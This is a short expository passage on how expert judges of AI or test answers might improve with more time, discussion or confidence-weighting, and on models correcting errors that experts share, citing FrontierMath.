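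Experts may also judge better with more time or in groups. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether judges improve when they have longer to think, discuss their answers, pool them or give more weight to confident ones. Some of these measures could make judgments worse when experts share a false belief. Weighting by confidence, for example, would give more influence to the chemists who were most confident about the misunderstood reaction.

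Mathematicians confirmed many of the errors that AI models had flagged in FrontierMath. A chemist might similarly accept a correction to the textbook account if a model explained what was wrong with it. This would work only if the model had not learned the same account and the chemist could check the explanation without relying on that account.
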